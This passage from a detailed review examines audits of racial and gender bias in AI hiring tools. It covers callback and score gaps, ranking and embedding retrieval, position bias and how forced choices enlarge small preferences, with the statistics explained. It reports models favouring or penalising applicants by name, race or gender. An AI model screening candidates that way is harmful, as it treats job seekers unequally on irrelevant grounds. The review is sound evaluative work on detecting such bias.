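| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | (−0.16) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
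| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | 871 | 904 | (+0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

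For GPT-3.5, both names got the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. The White name alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black name alone in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, and 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%, which is the callback gap. McNemar's test gives

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

This is far above the threshold of 3.84. Four pairs share each advertisement and are not fully independent, so the team also resampled whole advertisements. The 95% interval for the gap was 1.82 to 2.43 points.

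Veldanda and colleagues found no significant gap for GPT-3.5, but their sample was too small to detect one of this size. Even McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data, would probably have missed it. At the rates above, about 14 of their 240 Black–White pairs in IT would be discordant, split roughly ten to four. That gives a test statistic of (6 − 1)² / 14 ≈ 1.8, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Detecting a gap this size 80% of the time takes about 1,000 pairs.

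Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 reproduces the gap that researchers have found among employers. The gaps match in percentage points, but GPT-3.5 said yes to 91% of applicants, so its gap is proportionally smaller. Applicants with Black names received about 2% fewer yes answers than those with White names from GPT-3.5, and 8% fewer from the employers in the Kline study.

Claude 3 Haiku has no significant racial gap, but an individual applicant's result could still depend on the name. The model gave different answers to the White-named and Black-named applicants in 2,282 pairs, or 9.5%. Nearly one in five of the White-named applicants it advanced would have received a no under a Black name, and slightly more Black-named applicants would have received a no under a White one.

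GPT-oss-120b's answer was yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and profile design. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the model's row deserves less weight than the others.

### Has the bias reversed?

The main finding is that models favored White names and men in 2023, but from 2024 on favored Black names and women, or no group. The second half of this claim has good support. All thirteen later models, from eight developers, lean toward Black names, and seven of the gaps remain significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. Most of the gaps are small, though, with nine of the thirteen below 1 point.

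The first half rests on GPT-3.5 alone, and other evidence from the period conflicts with it. Claude 2.0 already favored women and non-white people in 2023. In another study, GPT-3.5 wrote more acceptance emails to women than to men, the opposite of its result here. The two teams may have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, but their prompts also differed a great deal. It seems safer to say that GPT-3.5 favored men when it answered this particular question than to say that models of its generation favored men.

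Most of the later models are small or cheap versions, with names like mini, flash and Haiku, and the panel contains no flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These are sensible models to test, since an employer with thousands of résumés may well choose a cheap one, but the results may not carry over to larger models. Gao and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 family, and an employer might leave it on.

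Another limitation is the single prompt, which gave the company, job title, location and date, but not the text of the advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" in a job advertisement lowered the scores that small open models gave to non-White candidates. A prompt without such text can't reveal this effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used different questions and found no Black–White hiring gap that survived correction in any model, whether it rated candidates or ranked them.

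Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction changed because models first learn a preference for White names from the text they are trained on (pretraining), and later training on how to behave (post-training, or alignment) has pushed newer models the other way. Tamkin and colleagues guessed something similar about Claude 2.0 in 2023, that it may have overgeneralized from training examples meant to counteract racism and sexism. Neither team tested the idea.

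As indirect evidence, Gao and colleagues point out that models with a larger lean toward Black names also tend to lean toward women, as they would if one kind of training caused both. But this pattern depends on GPT-3.5. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3, but without GPT-3.5 it is −0.07, which is close to zero. Among the later models, Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap but an unremarkable gender gap, while Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gender gap but an unremarkable racial gap.

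A direct test supports half of the explanation. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training. Each model chose between two candidates whose résumés stated their race and gender. Post-training made the advantage of Black candidates and of women about five times as large. But the models already slightly favored both groups before post-training, so it did not reverse a preference for White candidates.

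Gao and colleagues could still be right. Before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications either, and a model that chooses almost at random can't show much preference for anyone. The ten pairs also come from recent model families, and GPT-3.5 may have behaved differently before post-training.

### The newest models

The most recent audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026), covers four open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and the older GPT-oss-120b. None of the audits described here covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

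Roy and colleagues tested whether a model's yes-or-no answers depend on a candidate's qualifications, which most name audits assume. For each of 14 jobs in India, they wrote a résumé that met every requirement and a weaker version without the evidence for three required qualifications. They asked each model 20 times whether to shortlist or reject each version. DeepSeek shortlisted the weaker résumé less often than the full one in 12 of the 14 jobs, GPT-oss in 11, MiniMax in 5 and Nemotron in 2. When the researchers removed only one or two qualifications, Nemotron did not become stricter for any job.

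A model that shortlists a software engineer with or without the required skills is close to saturation, so finding no racial gap would be weak evidence that it is unbiased. But when Roy and colleagues asked the same four models for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no, removing all three qualifications lowered the average score for every job under three of the models and for 13 of the 14 jobs under MiniMax.

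The team also ran its test of American names on scores, using 400 first names from five racial and ethnic groups. Only Nemotron showed significant differences, in 29 comparisons between groups. For one orthopedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. Its shortlisting decisions correspond to a cutoff of about 56, so it would normally have shortlisted the résumé with either group's names.

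## Audits that ask the model for a score or a salary

A score can reveal shifts that a yes or no hides, as with the surgeon's résumé. But scores affect who is selected only once someone sets a cutoff, and the same gap can change the outcome for many applicants or for none, depending on where the cutoff is.

Much of the scoring evidence comes from GPT-3.5, because it was cheap and available for free in ChatGPT. The studies differ on which groups score higher, but most gaps are below 2 points on a 100-point scale.

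### Lower scores for minority names

*Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 in Dutch on 1,920 job advertisements from the public employment service in Flanders. It paired each advertisement with 18 copies of a suitable CV that differed only in the candidate's name, which signaled one of nine ethnic groups and one of two genders. The model rated from 1 to 100 how likely it would be to invite each candidate to an interview, producing 34,560 ratings in about eight hours.

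Applicants with Dutch names averaged 67.6 points. Every other group scored lower, by between 1.0 point (White American names) and 2.4 points (Eastern European names). The lower scores for White American names suggest that part of the gap comes from having a foreign name in a Dutch-language application. Black American names scored 0.9 points below White American ones, and Lippens attributes this difference mainly to ethnicity, since the language of the prompt should affect both groups alike. Women and men averaged about the same score.

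Gaps between single names can be much larger than gaps between groups, but they are also noisier. Gaetan Bihsinga averaged 62.6 points and Tanguy Mangala 69.7, although both names signal a Central African man. The study used 812 names, so each appeared only about 43 times. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, so the average for one name has a standard error of about 2. In a typical group of about 45 names, chance alone would put the highest and lowest averages about 9 points apart. A 7-point gap between two hand-picked names is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them differently.

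In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a similar racial penalty in English. They gave GPT-3.5 one résumé for each of ten US occupations, from cashier to chief executive, under 32 names, and repeated every request 50 times. They used three versions of the request, which asked the model to rate the résumé, to say how likely it would be to interview the candidate, or to say how likely it would be to hire them. When the model was asked for a rating, résumés with Asian names scored 1.1 points lower than those with White names, those with Black names 0.9 lower and those with Hispanic names 0.8 lower. The other two versions produced no significant racial difference, and none of the three produced a significant difference between women and men.

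The 48,000 scores come from only ten résumés and four names for each combination of race and gender. Repeating a request 50 times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it can't show whether the penalty would appear with ten other résumés.

Armstrong and colleagues had also planned a control without a name, heading some copies "Anonymous" and others "Anonymized". The two versions received quite different scores, so the team dropped them from the analysis. If such a small change in wording can move a score, a one-point gap between small sets of names may be partly due to the particular names chosen.

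In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the résumés itself, given only a name and the fact that the job was in the United States. Of the 80 résumés it wrote for Asian names, 15 included work and study in Asia. Three of the 80 for Hispanic names included work and study in Mexico, and none of those for White or Black names included experience abroad. The model evidently associated some names with being foreign, even though its scores for finished résumés differed by only about a point.

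### Higher scores for women

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in GPT-3.5's scores. (This is a separate team from An, Acquaye and colleagues, who studied acceptance emails.) They downloaded 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, randomly recombined the work histories, degrees and skills into about 361,000 invented résumés, and gave each one a name. On a 100-point scale, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than comparable white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

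When compared by race alone, Black applicants scored just 0.07 points below white applicants, because the higher scores of Black women offset most of the penalty for Black men. The pattern by race and gender persisted when the team added a full job advertisement to the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement.

The version that An, Huang and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 adds GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All five models favored women, according to the team's summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). The summary says in one place that most of the models penalized Black men and in another that all five did. The journal abstract makes the safer claim, referring to "many" models.

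*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models slightly favored women and non-White candidates. For each application to a Texas school district, the model read the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's video interview. It then wrote a paragraph on strengths and weaknesses, rated experience, professionalism and fit, and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

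The team reran GPT-3.5 with four rewordings of the prompt, without the written summary, without the interview, and with an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race. The model still favored women and minorities after every change. One odd phrase in the prompt is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, at least for GPT-3.5 and teaching jobs.

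A comparison of average scores leaves out applicants who receive no score. The supplement to the published paper shows that Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, failed to give a readable rating for about a quarter of the applications. It failed 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for White ones. A screening tool that discarded unreadable answers would drop these applicants without giving them a low score.

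*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) tested ten models for gender gaps by industry. Seven were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, and the bias was strongest in health care. Bias in one industry is weak evidence when a study tests several, but the direction agrees with the two larger studies. For eight of the ten models, the gap did not depend on the content of the résumé.

### From a score gap to a decision

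An, Huang and colleagues estimated how a difference of a third of a point out of 100 would affect applicants if an employer hired everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of their sample. If 350 of 1,000 white men passed, their estimates imply that 336 of 1,000 comparable Black men would pass, 14 fewer. Lippens made the same calculation for every possible cutoff. The table converts both sets of results into applicants per thousand.

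| Comparison | Average score gap | Cutoff | Pass per 1,000, first group | Pass per 1,000, second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | −0.30 | 80 | 350 | 336 | −14 |
| White men and white women | +0.22 | 80 | 350 | 364 | +14 |
| White men and Black women | +0.38 | 80 | 350 | 367 | +17 |
| Dutch and other names | −1.70 | 60 | 749 | 692 | −57 |
| Dutch and other names | −1.70 | 75 | 188 | 160 | −28 |

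The average gap and the decisions are connected by a simple identity. If the score *S* is a whole number from 0 to 100, its average equals the sum of the pass rates at all the cutoffs from 1 to 100:

average of *S* = P(*S* ≥ 1) + P(*S* ≥ 2) + … + P(*S* ≥ 100)

The gap in average score is the sum of 100 callback gaps, one for each cutoff. A gap of 0.3 points in the average score therefore means that the callback gap averages 0.3 percentage points across all cutoffs. Many cutoffs add almost nothing to the sum because nearly everyone passes them or nearly no one does. The gap must be larger than average somewhere in between, where an employer would set the cutoff. At a cutoff of 80, the gap was 1.4 percentage points for Black men, and at a cutoff of 60, it was 5.7 percentage points for applicants without Dutch names.

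Raising the cutoff from 60 to 75 in the Dutch test halves the number of applicants who lose out, but it also lowers the pass rate for applicants with other names from 0.92 to 0.85 times the rate for those with Dutch names. With a cutoff of 50 or less, nearly everyone passes, so the gap disappears. Gaebler and colleagues found the same tendency on their five-point scale, where the score gaps corresponded to differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates, with the largest differences at the highest cutoffs.

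Lippens cites a worldwide average of 29% fewer positive responses from human recruiters to minority applicants. GPT-3.5's gap of 8% to 15% is smaller, but the names and comparison groups differ too much for a strict ranking.

The figures in the table are net differences. An, Huang and colleagues gave each résumé only one name, so they could not count discordant pairs. If some Black men also gained from their names, more than 14 outcomes per thousand depended on the name.

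A 100-point scale also distinguishes fewer applicants than it seems to. In the Dutch test, GPT-3.5 scored 42% of applicants at exactly 70 and another 25% at exactly 50. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 160 scored 75 or more. An employer with 300 interview slots would have to fill most of the remaining slots from more than 400 people tied at 70, and the score gap can't be used to predict which of them the employer would choose.

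### When the reported gap is exactly zero

In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) reported no clear gender or racial bias in GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo or GPT-4o. They took 400 real pairings of a résumé with a job description, half of them good matches, across 40 occupations. They made 80 versions of each pairing by changing names and schools, and had twelve models score each version from 1 to 10. Nearly all the race and gender effects for the GPT models are listed as 0.0000.

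These zeros come partly from the statistical method. The team used a regression with L1 regularization, which chooses the effects β₁, β₂ and so on that minimize

(prediction error) + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …)

The second term penalizes each effect in proportion to its size. If an identity signal improves the predictions by less than its penalty, the method sets its effect to exactly zero. A zero therefore means that the effect was too small to keep, and the choice of λ sets the cutoff.

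A gap of 0.3 points out of 100 corresponds to about 0.03 on a ten-point scale. The method used only 800 scores per occupation and model, from ten pairings, so it could easily have removed a gap of that size. The zeros for GPT-3.5 rule out large biases but do not contradict the small ones that other teams found.

Iso and colleagues also checked whether the models could judge résumés. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen good match higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-3.5 reached about 0.80 and most of the newer models about 0.90, while Llama-1 did little better than chance. Llama-1 also showed racial bias in around 80% of occupations, but an employer would have no reason to use a model that can barely tell good matches from bad ones.

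Changing the school on the résumé affected scores in more occupations than changing the name did. For Llama-3.1, the school affected scores in 40% of occupations, up from 20% for its predecessor. The researchers call this implicit bias, but a school, unlike a name, can be evidence of academic ability. Graduates of more prestigious schools also did not always score higher. In most groups of occupations, for example, Llama-1 gave graduates of historically Black colleges higher scores than Ivy League graduates.

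### Asking for a salary

A lower salary offer harms a candidate even if the employer sets no cutoff. In tests by Gerszberg and colleagues, models hired women more often than men. The researchers also asked the models to rate each candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10 and, in a separate request, to name the total annual pay they would offer. The models generally rated women as more qualified, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average.

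The largest gap in the paper was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men when the names carried pronouns and the prompt included the instruction about diversity, equity and inclusion. The paper tested hundreds of combinations of model, industry, prompt and name set, with only five résumés per industry. With all industries pooled, the gap was under 3 cents. The paper also notes that American women working full time earn 84 cents per dollar earned by men, but that figure covers people with different jobs and experience, so it is a poor comparison for offers made on two copies of one résumé.

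Gerszberg and colleagues call the combination of better ratings and lower pay for women a double standard. The requests were independent, so no model considered a woman's qualifications and her salary together. Models may answer a question about pay by estimating what such a person usually earns, but answer a question about qualifications by assessing merit. The training text, in which women often earn less, could then affect the answer about pay more. The study did not test this explanation.

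Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person in many situations, including negotiations over a car. Across 42 prompt templates, names associated with Black women received the least advantageous outcomes, whereas in the 361,000-résumé study they scored highest. However, most of the advice did not concern hiring, and bargaining with a stranger may bring out different associations than reading a résumé.

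### Why the same group gains in one audit and loses in another

The table compares five studies of GPT-3.5. The gaps are on scales of about 100 points unless the table gives another.

| Study | Version | Setting | Jobs | Black names compared with White | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lippens | June 2023 | Belgium, in Dutch | 23 occupations | −0.9 (American names) | No clear difference |
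| Armstrong and colleagues | November 2023 | United States | 10 occupations | −0.9 on one wording of three | No significant difference |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Not given | Five US states | 20 entry-level jobs | −0.1 overall | +0.5 |
| Gaebler and colleagues | January 2024 | Texas | Teaching | Slightly higher (scale of 1 to 5) | Slightly higher (scale of 1 to 5) |
| Iso and colleagues | Not given | United States | 40 occupations | Close to zero (scale of 1 to 10) | Zero (scale of 1 to 10) |

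**Model and year.** Every row concerns OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so differences between developers can't explain these results. The two penalties come from earlier versions of the model than the advantage in Texas, but the country, jobs and names also changed, so the dates are weak evidence that OpenAI's updates made the difference. Knowing the exact version isn't enough to explain the results either. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) notes that one résumé study found extensive racial and gender bias in the June 2023 version, while Veldanda and colleagues found none.

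The two largest American studies also tested some of the same newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found higher scores for women, but their results on race differed. This may be partly because the Texas results combine Black men with Black women, so an advantage for the women could outweigh a penalty for the men.

**Country and language.** In the Dutch test, White American names scored 1.0 point lower than Dutch names, and Black American names scored lower than White American ones by about the same amount. A foreign name can therefore lower a score as much as a minority name, so a Belgian result for Arab or Turkish applicants may not hold in the United States.

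Armstrong and colleagues chose names that people associate about equally with the working and middle classes and rarely with immigrants. Gaebler and colleagues chose the names that best predicted race and gender in North Carolina's voter records. Such distinctive names probably suggest class more strongly, so if the models were penalizing applicants who seemed lower-class, Gaebler and colleagues' Texas study should have found the larger penalty for Black applicants. It found an advantage for them instead, so class is unlikely to explain the difference between these two studies.

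The near-zero gender gap in the Dutch test averages out opposite gaps in different occupations. Men averaged 66.8 as site managers and women 64.6, while women averaged 72.5 as sellers of clothing accessories and men 70.1. An audit of only one of these jobs would have reported a clear bias toward men or toward women, depending on the job. The Texas study covered only teaching, where most American workers are women. But the type of job does not explain every gap, since An, Huang and colleagues found an advantage for women both in jobs with many women and in jobs with few.

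Any two of these studies differ in more than one respect, so how much each difference affects the results remains unknown. Using the Texas names on the ten-occupation résumés, with one version of one model, would reveal more about the disagreement than another audit with a new design.

### Trying to provoke a bias

A small gap is reassuring only if the test could have detected a large one. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a preprint posted in July, therefore uses a positive control, a check that the method detects a difference known to exist. The study first confirmed that three current models, one of them open-weight, responded to real differences in candidates' quality. It then tried to bring out bias with weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and the kind of language employers use about culture fit.

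The race and gender gaps stayed very small under all these conditions. This consistency is better evidence than a single null result, and Vohra and Ravikiran also found no Black–White gap in the ratings they collected. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's results differ, but the small open models they tested may be more sensitive to phrases about cultural fit. Even a very small gap in average score can affect a dozen or more applicants per thousand if the cutoff falls where the scores are bunched.

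The open-weight model in *Minimal But Conditional* reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. The only systematic preference in the study was for candidates who seemed more experienced. Most of this preference, which at first looked like age bias, came from the way the résumés were built. A modest preference remained when the prompt was casual, as a busy recruiter's might well be.

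## Audits that rank candidates or choose between them

A model that ranks candidates has to put someone first, so even a slight preference can decide the outcome.

### Bloomberg's ranking of eight résumés

In 2024 the Bloomberg reporters Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti published *OpenAI's GPT Is a Recruiter's Dream Tool. Tests Show There's Racial Bias*. They used real job descriptions from Fortune 500 companies for four roles: financial analyst, HR specialist, software engineer and retail manager. For each role, GPT-4 wrote eight nearly identical résumés. The reporters gave each résumé a name from a different group (Black, White, Hispanic and Asian women and men), shuffled the order, and asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to rank the candidates. They repeated this 1,000 times per job. Also in 2024, Glazko and colleagues used rankings to study disability.

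An unbiased model would put each group first in 12.5% of rankings. Bloomberg reported that Black women's names came first for the software job 11% of the time, 36% less often than the most favored group's. For the analyst job, Asian women's names came first more than twice as often as Black men's, according to the Online News Association's award page for the project, *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*. The favored group varied by job. For example, GPT favored women for the HR role.

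Bloomberg published its counts but no significance tests. Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, a reply from the mock-interview company interviewing.io, supplied them. The chi-squared test adds up

(observed − expected)² / expected

over the eight groups and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a total at least that large. These are the resulting *p*-values.

| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
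|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | below 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| HR specialist | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Software engineer | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Retail manager | 0.22 | 0.67 |

GPT-3.5's preferences among the groups for the analyst and HR jobs are much larger than chance would be likely to produce, but the other six results could be chance. If an unbiased model ranked the eight groups at random 1,000 times, the group that came first most often would typically do so about 141 times, and the group that came first least often about 109 times. The ratio between them is 0.77, which is below the 0.8 warning threshold.

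However, the two accounts of the software job conflict. If 11% was 36% below the best group's rate, the best group came first about 17% of the time, and a gap that large over 1,000 rankings would be statistically significant. One of the published figures is probably wrong or uses a different base.

Lerner's subtitle, "ChatGPT isn't racist", goes too far. GPT-3.5 failed the test in two of the four jobs. GPT-4's four results are compatible with chance even when combined (*p* is about 0.11), but 1,000 rankings can't rule out a small preference, and Lerner concedes in a footnote that 10,000 might reveal one. The same footnote gives the loss for Black applicants as 1.5 percentage points, compared with the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. The loss is larger in relative terms, at about 12% compared with 8% among the employers, because the average candidate in this test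 came first 12.5% of the time.

### Ranking by similarity

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested a different kind of system. An embedding model doesn't answer questions. It turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. An employer can use it to find the résumés closest to a job description, much as a search engine finds pages close to a query. The test had five steps:

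1. The researchers put a name at the top of each of 554 résumés. The surname was always Williams, and the first name came from a list of 20 for each of four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men.
2. Three embedding models turned the résumés, and 571 job descriptions from the same nine occupations, into vectors.
3. For each résumé and job description in an occupation, the researchers computed the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. They averaged it over ten wordings of the search instruction.
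4. For each job description, they kept the 10% of résumés with the highest similarity.
5. For each model and occupation, they used a chi-squared test to check whether the groups had equal shares of the résumés kept.

Testing three models on nine occupations gave 27 tests of race and 27 of gender. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. (Since 8.6% of 27 isn't a whole number, these shares may pool several cutoffs.) Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's in 11.1%. White men had the advantage over Black men in every test that compared them.

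The 85.1% is a share of tests, not the share of selections that went to White applicants or the percentage by which their selection rate was higher. It doesn't measure the size of the advantage, because with enough data a test will detect a tiny one. A split of 51% to 49% becomes significant at about 9,600 selections. For miscellaneous managers, Wilson and Caliskan had 112 résumés, each under 80 names, and 92 job descriptions, so the top 10% comes to about 82,000 selections. If the test pooled them all, as the method's description suggests, a split of 50.4% to 49.6% would have counted as bias. The test also ignores that the selections aren't independent, since the same résumé appears under 80 names.

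The choice of names affects the result even more. For the main test, the researchers chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of web text as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When they used White names as rare as the Black names, the result reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

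So the models may have been responding to how common a name was. That would still disadvantage an applicant with a rare name such as Latisha, but it weakens the claim that the models treat White identity as a default. The frequency match is rough, too, because it counts strings of letters, so the counts for Kenya and May presumably include the country and the month. The Black men's list also includes Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which may signal religion as much as race.

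These results are weak evidence about chatbots. All three models were built from Mistral-7B, which was trained only to predict the next word, rather than from a chatbot trained in how to treat people. The lack of such training may partly explain why the main result conflicts with later chatbot audits, in which most models slightly favored Black names. The three models' results are also not independent, because the models share a base and one is a further-trained version of another.

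### Names, typos and line breaks

If a rare name can lower a résumé's rank, other irrelevant changes might too. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, using four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. They ranked résumés for 154 job postings, changed the names on the top five, and counted how many dropped out of that group.

Switching to a name of another race or gender removed 46% of the top five résumés on average. Switching to another name from the same group, such as from one White woman's name to another's, had nearly the same effect. The team also replaced the line breaks in a résumé with spaces and, in a separate test, introduced ten typos. These changes generally mattered less than names did, though replacing the line breaks removed 73% of the top five for Mistral's model.

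Part of this fragility comes from the measure. A résumé in the top five can hardly rise, so random variation in its similarity score shows up as a loss. The main set of résumés was also synthetic and heavy on technology jobs, with many near-ties. Averaged over several cutoffs, name changes pushed about 32% of these résumés below the cutoff, compared with 25% in a second set from the data-sharing site Kaggle.

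Each model's rankings also favored one gender. If names only added noise, replacing a man's name with a woman's would remove as many résumés from the top five as the reverse. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of the top-five résumés, while changing a woman's name to a man's removed 28%. The other three models favored women, so a woman's chances would depend on which company's model the employer used.

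Seshadri and colleagues also repeated Wilson and Caliskan's kind of test. When they tested each job posting separately, the groups were significantly uneven for 3.7% of postings, which is no more than chance would produce. When they pooled the postings for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.7%. They attribute the increase mainly to the larger sample rather than to any change in how the models selected résumés. This is good evidence that the 85.1% would have been much lower if Wilson and Caliskan had tested one job description at a time.

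A chatbot might then summarize the résumés that pass this stage of hiring. The team gave the same résumé different identities and compared the summaries on measures such as reading ease and positive tone. Changing gender made almost no difference for any of the six models. Changing race made a significant difference in about 17% of tests for Mixtral 8x7B, the most affected model.

### Two CVs, one job

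Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 chatbots choose the better of two candidates. Each model read a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and made its choice, then chose again with the names swapped. The test covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions each, and produced 30,690 usable decisions.

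The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. The preference for women was significant in all 22 models and in every profession except carpentry. It was stronger in professions that employ more women. Stating the candidate's gender on the CV raised the share of women chosen to 58.9%.

A model that chose on the CVs alone would pick the same CV before and after the names were swapped, so it would choose the woman once and the man once. For women to reach 56.9% of selections, the models must have chosen the woman both times in at least 14% of pairs, which means the name determined the choice in those pairs.

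Rozado then replaced the names with neutral labels, "Candidate A" for the man and "Candidate B" for the woman. The preference for women disappeared, but the models now chose A 52.3% of the time. An auditor who didn't know about the labels would have reported a small bias toward men. When Rozado alternated the labels between men and women, the models chose men and women equally often. This result was inevitable because nothing in the text then connected a CV with a gender, but it confirms that the setup was sound.

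The order of the CVs had about twice the effect of gender. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, a 27-point gap between first and second position, compared with a 14-point gap between women and men. If the two effects combine independently, a woman would win about 70% of the time when listed first and about 43% when listed second. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) also reports that position bias is typically stronger than gender bias.

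Position bias can also favor later candidates. One of Rozado's 22 models preferred the second candidate, and Roy and colleagues found that all four of the newer open models they tested preferred later résumés. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger of two résumés 58% more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. When the models chose among four résumés, they were most likely to pick the strongest when it came last, and less likely the closer it was to the top.

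Nemotron and DeepSeek chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues infer that the weaker résumé was more likely to win in that order, but their question also allowed a tie, which may account for some of these failures. In either case, an employer can't correct for position by assuming that the first candidate has the advantage. It is safer to submit every pair in both orders and distrust any answer that changes.

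### How a forced choice enlarges a small preference

Suppose a model rates two copies of one résumé, giving Emily's 70.1 out of 100 and Lakisha's 70.0. Suppose also that in some versions of the test, being listed first adds 0.3 points. The model always picks the copy with the higher total.

| Question | Emily succeeds | Lakisha succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Advance everyone who scores 60 or more | 100% | 100% |
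| Choose one, position has no effect | 100% | 0% |
| Choose one, first place adds 0.3, Emily always first | 100% | 0% |
| Choose one, first place adds 0.3, Lakisha always first | 0% | 100% |
| Choose one, first place adds 0.3, each first half the time | 50% | 50% |

In this example, the model's preference for Emily is worth a tenth of a point, which changes no results at a cutoff of 60 but can decide a choice between two résumés. Because the model also favors the résumé listed first, an auditor who always listed Emily first would see the same 100-percentage-point gap in selection rates even if the model had no preference between the names. Alternating the order removes that error, but it also hides the preference for Emily, which is too small to overcome the advantage of first place. To detect it, the auditor would need to vary the quality of the résumés so that some comparisons were close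 enough for a tenth of a point to matter.

Most models are less rigid than this. If the comparison also contains random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and position has no effect, Emily wins about 54% of the time, so a rating difference of 0.1 points still produces a gap of 8 percentage points. GPT-4 was closer to the rigid case in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024). The prompts aimed to give the target candidate even odds, but GPT-4's probability of choosing that candidate was often near zero or one, and it changed markedly when the candidates were listed in a different order.

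Rozado's results also show a small difference growing when models must choose. When the models rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher, which Rozado calls negligible, and no single model's difference was significant. But if the differences between paired ratings follow a bell curve, models forced to choose would pick the woman's copy about 54% of the time, roughly halfway from an even split to the one Rozado observed.

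The enlarged gap can still matter in practice, because an employer with one opening has to choose. If a model breaks every near-tie in favor of the same group, the other group loses all of them. But the percentage depends heavily on how many near-ties the test contains, and Rozado's CVs were closely matched because language models had written them from similar prompts.

### Picking the better candidate, or neither

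A model could also answer that two candidates are equal. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models declare ties correctly.

One audit used language models to write a résumé for each of 186 job descriptions, meeting exactly the required qualifications. It made better versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications and worse versions by removing one to three required ones. For equal pairs, it reworded a résumé without changing the qualifications and gave each version a different race or gender. Nine models compared the pairs and could choose either candidate or abstain.

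The table shows how six of the nine did on software engineering jobs. The share that chose the weaker candidate is 100% minus the shares for correct choices and abstentions.

| Model | Chose the better candidate | Abstained wrongly | Chose the weaker candidate | Abstained on equal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 95% |
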